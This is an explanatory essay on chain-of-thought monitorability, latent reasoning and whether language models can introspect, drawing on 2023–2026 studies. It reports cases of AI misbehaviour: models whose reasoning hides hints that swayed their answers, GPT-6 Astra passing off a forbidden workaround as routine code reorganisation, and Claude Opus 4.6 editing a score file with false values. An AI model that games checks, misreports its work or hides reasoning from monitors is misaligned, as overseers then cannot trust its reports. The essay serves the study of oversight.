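Nobody has built a highly capable network whose weights people can read, but most of today's strongest language models write something in plain language before answering. This chain of thought can include thousands of words of calculations, plans and corrections. If a model has to reason in this text to reach its answer, people may be able to follow the reasoning without deciphering the weights.

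### Text as working memory

A transformer writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it computes lists of numbers, called vectors, in a fixed series of layers. A layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but a higher layer's results can reach a lower layer only through the token the model writes and then reads as new input.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a long enough series of reasoning steps must pass through the text at some point. For example, the Collatz rule takes 111 steps to get from 27 to 1. If a model has 60 layers and each step takes at least one, it can't complete all 111 steps before writing its next token unless it has memorised the result or learned a shortcut. If it writes 82, 41, 124, 62 and so on, each step can start from the number it has just written.

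### How much can a token carry?

Text is a narrow channel compared with the vectors inside the network. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each, the limits are:

```
one token:   log2(100,000) = 16.6 bits
one vector:  4,096 × 16    = 65,536 bits
```

By this count, one vector can hold as much information as about 3,900 tokens. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison but multiplies the vector's length by the "effective" bits per number, which may be far fewer than 16.

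Both figures are upper limits, and a model may use much less. After "the United States of", the next word is almost certain, so it carries close to zero bits. If a network treats 0.5001 and 0.5002 alike, the last digit carries no information for it.

Besides the text, an ordinary transformer keeps the vectors it computed for earlier tokens, and its higher layers can use them later. A written step may therefore come with information that readers can't see.

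### Reasoning without words

Latent reasoning removes the bottleneck by letting the model feed vectors back into itself. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes how this works in two systems, Coconut and CODI. The model reads the question and computes a vector in its top layer. It then takes that vector, sometimes after a further transformation, as its next input instead of using it to choose a token. After a set number of these steps, it goes back to writing tokens and gives its answer. Coconut's developers trained it by replacing more and more of the written reasoning with vectors, while CODI learns to compress written reasoning into them.

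In another approach, recurrent depth, the model runs a token's vectors through the same block of layers several times before writing anything. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also mentions hybrids that mix written and unwritten steps to keep some of the reasoning readable.

One reported gain is that the model can explore several possibilities at once. Someone who plans a route in words has to discuss each option in turn. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, reports that a single Coconut vector can combine several such paths, so the model can search them in parallel before settling on one.

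Latent reasoning may also need less computing power. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, says that models with recurrent depth have matched standard ones while using 50 to 90% less. He doesn't name the studies, so the range is only a rough guide.

The drawback is that the intermediate steps become unlabelled parts again. If the route planner picks the tunnel, no sentence records why it rejected the coast road. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) is more optimistic. It reports that probes, which are simple detectors trained to find particular information, identified reasoning steps in the vectors. Shifting the vectors in directions the probes had identified also improved the model's answers, which is good evidence that the probes found something the model uses. But researchers have to decide in advance what a probe should detect,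 whereas someone reading a paragraph of reasoning may find a reason nobody thought to look for.

### Do the words give the causes?

Written reasoning can be readable and still leave out what produced the answer. In 2023, before today's reasoning models existed, Turpin and colleagues added biases to prompts, for example by always putting the correct answers to the sample questions in the same position. The models' answers shifted toward that position, but their written reasoning didn't mention the pattern.

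In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. They asked each model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint pointing to a different answer. When the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%.

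Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. He asked each model 498 questions, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 70% of them. The rate ranged from 40% for the lowest model to 90% for the highest, and a model's size had little to do with it. It also depended on the hint:

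| The hint | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags in the prompt list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the suggested answer to the top of the list, rarely changed what the models chose.

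In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of cases, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests three reasons: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and he counted more kinds of remark as acknowledgment.

The last reason could explain a lot. Young judged the same cases in two ways. For the professor hint, counting certain key phrases, such as "the professor believes", as acknowledgment gave 97.3%, while using a language model to judge whether the reasoning actually relies on the hint gave 53.9%. The results can differ because a text can mention the professor and then argue for B from the chemistry alone. Some of the switches may also be accidents, because almost any change to a prompt can change an answer, and in those cases there was no influence to acknowledge.

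Measured faithfulness also depends on the choice of hints. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single percentage therefore can't describe how faithful a model's reasoning is.

The chain of thought still reveals much more than the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports a second analysis of nearly the same cases. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. They appeared in the answer alone in only 0.5% of cases, and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models, referred to the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its 819 answers. The method is crude because it counts any use of words like "source" or "consistent", which can appear for other reasons, but such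 stray words alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for cases where models justify the same answer to contradictory questions. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then answer yes again when the rivers are swapped, with a different argument each time. At least one argument is then wrong, and a general tendency to answer yes may explain both answers better than the arguments do. Reasoning models still did this, though less than older models.

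### Text that a task requires

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between text that a model needs for a task and text that it tends to write anyway. A model has to write down intermediate results if a problem takes more steps than its layers can perform. It could answer an easier problem immediately, so the reasoning it writes may only comment on a choice it has already made.

The hint experiments mostly use easy tasks. A model needs no working memory to copy the answer B from a prompt, so it can do so without writing anything about it. Korbak and colleagues criticise existing tests of faithfulness for relying on simple questions and for not separating the two kinds of text. If a model rarely acknowledges the hints on such questions, that is therefore weak evidence about a model that spends an hour planning a change to a large program.

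Researchers can check whether a model depends on its written reasoning by changing the text. If they cut a chain of thought short or insert a mistake and the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the part they changed. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 and found that the effect on answers varied greatly from task to task. He also cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who could tell from a model's activations that it had often settled on an answer early and then kept writing.

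Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to reach an answer, the text may not fully explain that answer. The model could use words in senses that people don't recognise, or write down the arithmetic but not why it chose that method. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore scores text separately on legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). A tidy two-line summary of an hour's work would score well on legibility but badly on coverage.

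### What training does to the text

Language models initially write reasoning that people can follow because they first learn from human writing. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for correct answers, whether or not people can follow the steps. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained for results drifted from ordinary English.

In a more recent case, developers trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples of good reasoning, and Young notes that its reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. OpenAI's mathematics models likewise produced solutions that became harder for people to follow and check when the models were graded only on the final answer. But these cases don't show that the drift is inevitable, and the reasoning models Young tested still wrote text he could search for English keywords.

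Developers could try to fix this by rewarding clear reasoning as well, but the model might learn to write reasoning that looks good to the grader, which would make the text more plausible and less faithful. Korbak and colleagues warn that this can happen even if nobody grades the reasoning. The same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to please people can change the reasoning too. They also worry that showing the reasoning to users would pressure companies to make it look harmless. Still, they think some direct training of the reasoning could make models safer, and they don't want developers to preserve its present form whatever the consequences.

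### What developers agreed to measure

The paper by Korbak and colleagues is a joint statement by about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations. It discusses monitorability, or how well an observer can infer what a model is doing from its chain of thought. This is a looser standard than faithfulness, because an incomplete account of the reasoning behind a program can still contain the sentence that reveals a shortcut, such as "the tests only check the first case".

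The statement recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. To preserve monitorability, a company might have to reject a cheaper design that reasons in vectors, or go back to an earlier version of a model because later training had made its written reasoning less informative.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such measurements. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did, such as whether a hint changed its answer or which theorem it used in a proof. OpenAI compares monitors that are given only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answers, or everything.

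The score multiplies the share of yes cases the monitor gets right by the share of no cases it gets right. A monitor that recognises 80% of the cases where a hint mattered and 90% of those where it didn't scores 0.72, while one that always answers yes scores zero. In these tests, longer reasoning generally leads to higher scores, so another drawback of readability is the computing power needed for the extra tokens.

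### GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the monitorability of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", its predecessor. The system card attributes most of the drop to shorter chains of thought, which leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. Astra is also more likely to write almost nothing before it answers. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of equal length, the gap between the models was smaller for longer chains.

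The gap did not close in every test. In one, researchers added a patient's opinion to a medical question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the model's reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them. Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than the earlier model's did, the reverse of the pattern Young found. In some programming tasks with no legitimate solution, Astra's reasoning described a forbidden workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while the earlier model's reasoning more openly called it a way around the rule.

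News reports focused on another possible cause, recurrent depth. Kahn describes a report in The Information, a technology publication, that part of Astra uses it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if this was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*).

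The relevant measure is depth, and running a block of 20 layers three times allows as many steps in a row as a stack of 60 layers. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, points out that looping doesn't in itself suppress the chain of thought. It may let a model get by with fewer written steps, but so would making an ordinary model larger. Doubling the depth is still enough to matter for some tasks. In the Collatz example, a model with 120 layers instead of 60 could in principle do all 111 steps without writing any down.

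Several critics were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Both men had signed the 2025 joint statement. According to TNW (2026), the two sides had agreed fourteen months earlier on what developers should do.

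Astra also follows instructions about how to write its reasoning more closely than earlier models do. OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes in architecture did not cause this, but that claim does not cover the shorter chains of thought.

Astra can also do far more than earlier models when OpenAI prevents it from writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that it may be able to manage tasks about ten times as long as earlier models could this way, measured by how long the tasks take a person. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer this mode to customers, but the result means that fewer tasks now require written reasoning. OpenAI warns that if monitorability keeps falling like this in future generations, its current monitoring would soon leave it much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

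## Does an AI know how it works?

The fewer steps a model has to write down, the more people must rely on asking it what it did. MYCIN could answer a doctor's WHY question because its developers had programmed it to record the rules it tried. Language models have no such built-in record, so their explanations of themselves are faithful only if training has given them some way to describe their internal states.

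### Why a system might lack insight into itself

A language model learns to explain its reasoning from text in which people explain theirs. It learns to get answers right because training changes its weights in whatever way reduces errors. Ordinary training never compares the explanation with the method that produced the answer, so the two can differ without penalty.

The model may also use information that it cannot describe. A state in one layer can influence the next word without affecting the parts of the network that would describe that state if someone asked.

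Another argument is that a system with a fixed amount of memory can't hold a complete, separate copy of that memory and still have room for anything else. The copy would also have to contain a copy of itself, and so on without end.

This argument rules out less than it seems to. The following line of Python prints its own text exactly:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The line needs no second copy because it uses one stored piece of text both as a template and as the words that fill the template's gap. A program can therefore access all of its own code.

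A description can also be much shorter than the thing it describes. A few lines of trigonometry cover nearly everything the clock network does, and a larger network would have room for those lines. Compression has limits, though. A memory of 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and a self-model of 900 bits can distinguish at most 2⁹⁰⁰ of them, so on average at least 2¹⁰⁰ states must share each description. But most of the differences between those states may not matter, just as a driver can use a fuel gauge to decide when to stop without knowing nearly everything else about the car.

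Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, has a rough internal signal for whether it knows enough to answer a question. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that, by default, the model says it doesn't have enough information. When a prompt contains a familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, certain features inside the model suppress this default and it answers. It declines to answer questions about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, but when researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, it said that Batkin plays chess. The signal also fails without such interference, because a name can be familiar even if the model has no other information about the person.

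So limited memory doesn't prevent useful self-knowledge. A complete copy of its own weights wouldn't guarantee that a model understood itself, because developers already have such a copy and still can't explain the model's answers.

### People also misreport their reasons

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour and give whatever explanation seems plausible. In one study, shoppers chose among identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They tended to pick the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone, when asked, denied that position had affected their choice.

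Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's accounts of what had influenced them were much like the guesses of outsiders who knew only the situation. This suggests that people often explain themselves with the same general theories they would apply to a stranger. Their explanations can still be right, but only when those theories are right.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Anthropic's researchers traced the computation and found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out its last digit. If the estimate is between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

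When asked how it got 95, the model described the method schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5. That method is correct, but the researchers found a different one inside the model. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic internally.

The false account could mislead someone trying to predict the model's mistakes. If the model carried digits, it might sometimes fail to carry, which would affect only sums that need a carry and would make them 10 too small. A bad estimate could make any sum 10 too small or 10 too large.

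The model's accounts are sometimes accurate. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote out its steps, and the researchers found features for one of them, the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had calculated the answer, but the researchers found no evidence of a calculation. However, their tools capture only a fraction of the model's computation, so they may have missed part of its method in any of these cases.

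### Which internal states can a model put into words?

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the internal states that a model can talk about. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the words the model says, now or later in the text. They calculated these effects on 1,000 passages and averaged them. If h is the list of activations at that layer and f is the list at the last layer, the calculation is roughly:

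```
J      = average of (change in f / small change in h)
scores = U × J × h
```

U is the fixed table the model uses to turn its last activations into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are the ones h would, on average, lead the model to say.

Averaging across contexts separates patterns of activation that generally make the model more likely to say a word from those that do so only in one context. Suppose strengthening a pattern raises the score of "soccer" by 0.4 in a passage about sport, 0.3 in one about schools and 0.2 in one about Brazil. The average is 0.3, so the lens links the pattern to "soccer". Strengthening another pattern may raise the score by 0.9 in one passage and lower it by 0.45 in each of two others. The average is then zero, so the lens doesn't link that pattern to the word.

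The lens yields one pattern for each word. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be made by combining a few of these patterns. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 of the patterns are active, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

The model's reports depend heavily on this small share. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "soccer". When the researchers replaced the soccer pattern with the one for rugby, Claude said "rugby".

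They also tested whether other activations would have worked equally well. They recorded a fuller representation of each concept and split it into the part inside the J-space, typically 6 or 7% of the variation, and the rest. Swapping only the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest.

The J-space also carries intermediate results. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider. "Spider" appeared in the lens but not in the prompt or the answer. When researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

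Claude also uses information that is not in the J-space. It tracks the length of each line of text so that it can start a new line in the right place. While Claude continued a passage, no numbers appeared in the lens. When researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and Claude answered 46. Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65, but did not change where Claude broke its lines. Claude had already been using the line's length, but the length became available for it to report only when researchers asked for it.

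### What the model can do without these states

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest J-space patterns at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, recognised whether a text was positive or negative, and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But when they removed the patterns from the widest band of layers, it failed almost all the questions that required an unspoken step, such as the one about the spider. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its mathematics suffered much less when it could write out its steps, probably because the text then held results that would otherwise have been in the J-space.

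This doesn't mean that Claude can describe a tenth of what it does. The lens finds only concepts that match a single token, so it misses those that need a phrase, and Gurnee and colleagues consider its picture incomplete. It also doesn't show how the model gets its results. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in that order at successive layers, but not how the model added 4 and 17.

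A model may also be able to report something and not do so. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score. It edited the score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared in the lens as it typed the false values. If a model leaves the cheating out of its account of such an episode, it may still have been able to report it.

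The research borrows from a theory that information in the human brain becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that many other processes can use. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the theory, wrote one of the responses that Anthropic commissioned. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) find close parallels between the brain's workspace and the J-space, which has a limited capacity and which many parts of the network read from and write to. In the same collection, Neel Nanda replicates some of the findings on a model whose weights are public.

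The two neuroscientists also list differences. Human working memory usually holds three or four items, while the J-space holds 25 patterns, although later analysis suggests that these patterns make up only about six separate ideas. Unlike a brain, a transformer has no activity that sustains itself between inputs, no body and no lasting memory of events.

Dehaene and colleagues think people can genuinely introspect, but mostly about slow, step-by-step thinking. Visual illusions, for instance, can distort what people say they see without misleading their hands when they reach for the object. They suspect that the J-space has similar limits and give Claude's addition as an example, but note that the evidence is still limited.

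They also distinguish making information widely available from monitoring oneself, and see only preliminary signs of self-monitoring in Claude. In one example, researchers told the model not to think about something, but it did anyway, and the word "damn" then appeared in the J-space.

### What could an outside observer have guessed?

A model can make true statements about itself without introspection. For example, it may correctly describe itself as a transformer because its training data included this fact. Researchers therefore look for privileged access, which means that the model can use information about its internal state that is unavailable to someone who sees only its inputs and outputs. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, compare this access to the way people know they are hungry. You can tell that you are hungry without watching yourself, but others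 have to go by what you say and do.

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues reported that models seemed to have access to information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. They trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as whether its answer to a question would be an even number. It made these predictions better than a second model that had the same information about the first model's behaviour.

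Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this result fits privileged access. But they note, as Binder's team did, that the model could succeed by simulating itself. Someone can work out whether they would laugh at a joke by imagining hearing it, without knowing why they find it funny. Similarly, a model that can run the same computation on an imagined prompt doesn't need to know how the computation works.

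Siyuan Song and colleagues published two less favourable results in 2025. One concerned temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. An earlier study had found that a model could report its own temperature after writing a sentence. As Aoki and colleagues recount, Song's team asked a model for either a "crazy" or a "factual" sentence. The model generally reported a high temperature after crazy sentences and a low one after factual ones, whatever the real setting was. A different model could guess the temperature just as well from the same prompt and sentence.

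The other result concerned models' judgements about language. A model's reports about itself seemed to have an advantage over another model's reports, but Song's team found that the similarity between the models largely explained this advantage.

Based on such results, Song and colleagues proposed a stricter definition, under which a self-report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could work out with the same amount of computing or less. This standard is sensible for users, who gain little by asking a model about itself if an outsider's guess is just as good. It is less suitable for deciding where a report came from, because a report can come from inside even when outsiders could reach the same conclusion, just as you can feel your own hunger when everyone else can hear your stomach rumbling.

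### Injecting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tried to create an internal state that the text would not reveal. To get a pattern for bread, for example, he would record a model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtract its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

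To count as introspective, a report had to be accurate and depend on the internal state it described. The model also had to identify the state without inferring it from its own earlier words. Finally, the model had to represent that it was in that state, because it could be disposed to say "bread" without representing that it was thinking about bread. Lindsey did not test this last condition directly, but counted a trial as a success only if the model reported detecting something before it named the word.

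With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. The injections didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply making it more agreeable.

The model still usually failed. After Lindsey injected "ocean", for example, it answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When it succeeded, it often added details that Lindsey could not check, such as that a thought felt too intense.

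In a related experiment, he inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model replied that the word was an accident. When he also injected the bread pattern into its earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account of its own intentions therefore depended on an earlier internal state, and someone who can change that state can make the account false.

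### Can a general alarm explain the results?

Singh and colleagues think these conclusions go beyond the evidence. They agree that introspection requires privileged access, but add that a report must come from a representation about an internal state, not just from the state itself. For example, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever total activity exceeds a limit might be right most of the time, but it monitors only total activity.

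Singh and colleagues first checked experiments in which models had to predict labels that researchers calculated from the models' own activations. Li Ji-An and colleagues had run one such test with short descriptions of good and bad actions. When Singh and colleagues used labels that still came from the activations but no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the most common label. In a second version of the test, a simple classifier that saw only the input predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

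Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had studied what happens when a text contradicts something a model knows, for example by saying that the capital of France is Rome. They measured from the activations how strongly the model favoured Paris and how strongly it favoured Rome, and sorted each result into one of three levels. The model then had to predict the level. Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a classifier that saw only the two words "France" and "Rome", with no sign that anything was wrong:

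| What to predict | Model | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B: strength of the known fact | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B: strength of the false claim | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B: strength of the known fact | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B: strength of the false claim | 42% | 50% |

They suspect that the classifier relies on simple properties such as how common the names are, since models learn more about things that texts mention often. Whatever the reason, the model can succeed without examining its own beliefs.

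Concept injection is harder to explain this way because the injected word isn't in the prompt. But Lindsey only compared injected trials with normal ones, so a model could do well by reporting that something was odd. Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain thing but left its activations unchanged.

When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could answer only "injection" or "no injection", they reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with very few false alarms on normal trials. But they also frequently reported an injection in the gaslight trials. When the researchers added a third option, that the text had manipulated the model, Llama did little better than chance and tended to choose injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

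These were other models, because nobody outside Anthropic can inject concepts into Claude. An alarm alone also couldn't explain Claude's successes, because Claude had to name the right word. However, injecting a concept pushes a model towards saying the word for it, so an alarm combined with this push might explain them.

Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence against the simplest version of that explanation. They injected a pattern for "lightning" only while Claude was reading the question. Claude later named lightning in the right place in its answer, and the pattern didn't make it say the word earlier. But Claude might behave the same way if the word just stood out strangely in its memory of the question, so the experiment doesn't settle whether Claude represents its own state.

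Researchers also disagree about whether models can control their internal states. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens. Aoki and colleagues made the task harder by not telling models what to think about. Four open models repeated a fixed sentence for 50 turns and tried to raise a score that the researchers secretly calculated from the models' activations. Some models raised the score on some types of sentence, but the effects were small and inconsistent. A model may be able to keep a named concept active without being able to find an unnamed internal state by trial and error.

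### Do the report and the behaviour have the same cause?

Researchers can also examine the weights behind a self-report instead of relying only on what the report says. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained versions of the open model Qwen3 to choose products for fictional characters. Each character had five preferences, set at random so that common sense would not reveal them. With only two preferences, a character's view of washing machines might be:

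```
score     = -80 × noise + 40 × capacity
machine A = -80 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.9 = -4
machine B = -80 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.4 = 0
```

This character prefers machine B. The training data contained the choices but never the numbers −80 and 40. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature. They then correlated its answers with the weights they inferred from its choices. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no relation.

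Early in training, the largest version's choices already matched the characters' preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports of its preferences hardly matched its choices (0.25). Later, the correlation for its choices had risen slightly to 0.92, and the one between its reports and choices had risen to 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report its preferences.

The later version relied on preference information in earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this may have made the preferences available to the mechanisms that produce the model's verbal reports. To test this, they took a smaller version that couldn't report its preferences accurately and trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became markedly more accurate. A model may therefore fail to describe something because it stores the information where those mechanisms can't use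 it.

The researchers also measured how much each newly trained weight contributed to choosing and to reporting, in 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. The similarity between the weights used for the two tasks averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. The accurate models' choices and reports thus seem to share a cause, and the test doesn't require reading the reports.

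The test can't yet establish whether a particular model is accurate, because the two groups' scores overlap. It is also unclear whether such a report would meet Song's definition. Atkinson and colleagues recovered each model's preferences from the outside, by applying a standard statistical method to 16 choices.

### What each side can claim

There is good evidence that some of a model's self-reports depend on its internal states, because changing the state changes the report. Accurate reports also sometimes emerge without specific training. These findings support the view that models can introspect, but they don't show that models do so reliably, or that an accurate report must come from a representation of the model's own state.

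The sceptics have shown that the prompt alone was enough for several celebrated successes, and that some models confuse an injected thought with an odd instruction. This doesn't prove that models have no insight into themselves, and Singh and colleagues explicitly avoid that conclusion. They think developers could probably train models to tell injected thoughts from odd instructions, and that researchers will need evidence from inside the models to interpret that success.

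Both sides mostly argue about whether a model can report what it is representing, such as soccer or the ocean. Explaining how it reached an answer is harder. The washing machine experiment comes closest to doing this, since the five numbers describe how the model chooses. But the researchers picked a rule that fits on one line, and their question named the five quantities the model had to report. Someone who asks a model how it adds two numbers, or why it thinks a joke will offend people, can't name the relevant quantities in advance.

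## Can an AI's explanation of itself be tested or trained to be true?

People can test a model's explanation of itself without understanding its internals. Suppose a model's explanation for predicting that a joke will offend people is that the joke mocks an accent. This implies that the model would judge the joke differently without the accent, so anyone can rewrite the joke, ask again and compare the answers. The test doesn't depend on the model's honesty or on its having accurate information about how it reaches its judgements.

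### Changing the question

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car kills four men if it goes straight on and four women if it swerves. The model chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures.

That principle doesn't mention sex, so it implies that the car should also go straight on if the men and women swap places. But when the researchers swapped them, the model chose to swerve and kill the four men. The explanation therefore left out something that affected the choice. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

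This is a counterfactual test, because it depends on what the model would have done if the input had been different. Models generate words partly at random, so asking each version many times is safer than relying on a single pair of answers. A vague explanation such as "I weighed all the factors" can't fail the test, because it predicts nothing. An explanation can also pass without being faithful. Claude's claim that it carries digits when adding 36 and 59 correctly predicts its answer of 95, even though it adds in another way.

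### Do a model's own explanations help others predict it?

Mayne and colleagues applied the test on a large scale. They turned records from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease and income, into yes-or-no questions. They then made 7,000 pairs, each with two questions from the same dataset that differed in at most two facts. Both questions came from real records, so neither described an impossible case.

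Each of 18 models answered the questions and explained its answers. Five other models then tried to predict its answer to the changed question, once with the explanation and once without. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

```
gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without)
       / (1 − accuracy without)
```

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The average gain was 6.0% on moral dilemmas and 42.8% on questions about diabetes. But 13 to 15% of explanations from the two smallest models led all five predictors to the wrong answer, as did 6 to 9% of those from various larger models.

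Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. The researchers therefore replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations gave larger gains in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those from models in other families.

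So outsiders' explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Part of the remaining advantage may come from reasoning that a model wrote before its answer, which an outsider didn't see. The Gemma 3 models, which don't write such reasoning, had the smallest advantage, but they still had one.

### Training a model to predict itself

Developers can also use the results of counterfactual tests as training data. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built an automated system that looks for odd behaviour in a model's replies and investigates its causes. One case concerned this piece of code:

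```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`randomNum(10, 2)` picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so the result is from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 27B got this range wrong in 26 of 30 replies, for instance by giving it as 2 to 9. The investigator, a second model, proposed that the names "max" and "min" might have caused the error. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 replies.

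Each such experiment produces a question with a known answer, such as whether renaming the two parameters would change the model's description. Karvonen and colleagues counted the answer as yes if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as no if the change was at most 15 points. They trained two Qwen models on tens of thousands of these questions about the models' own behaviour.

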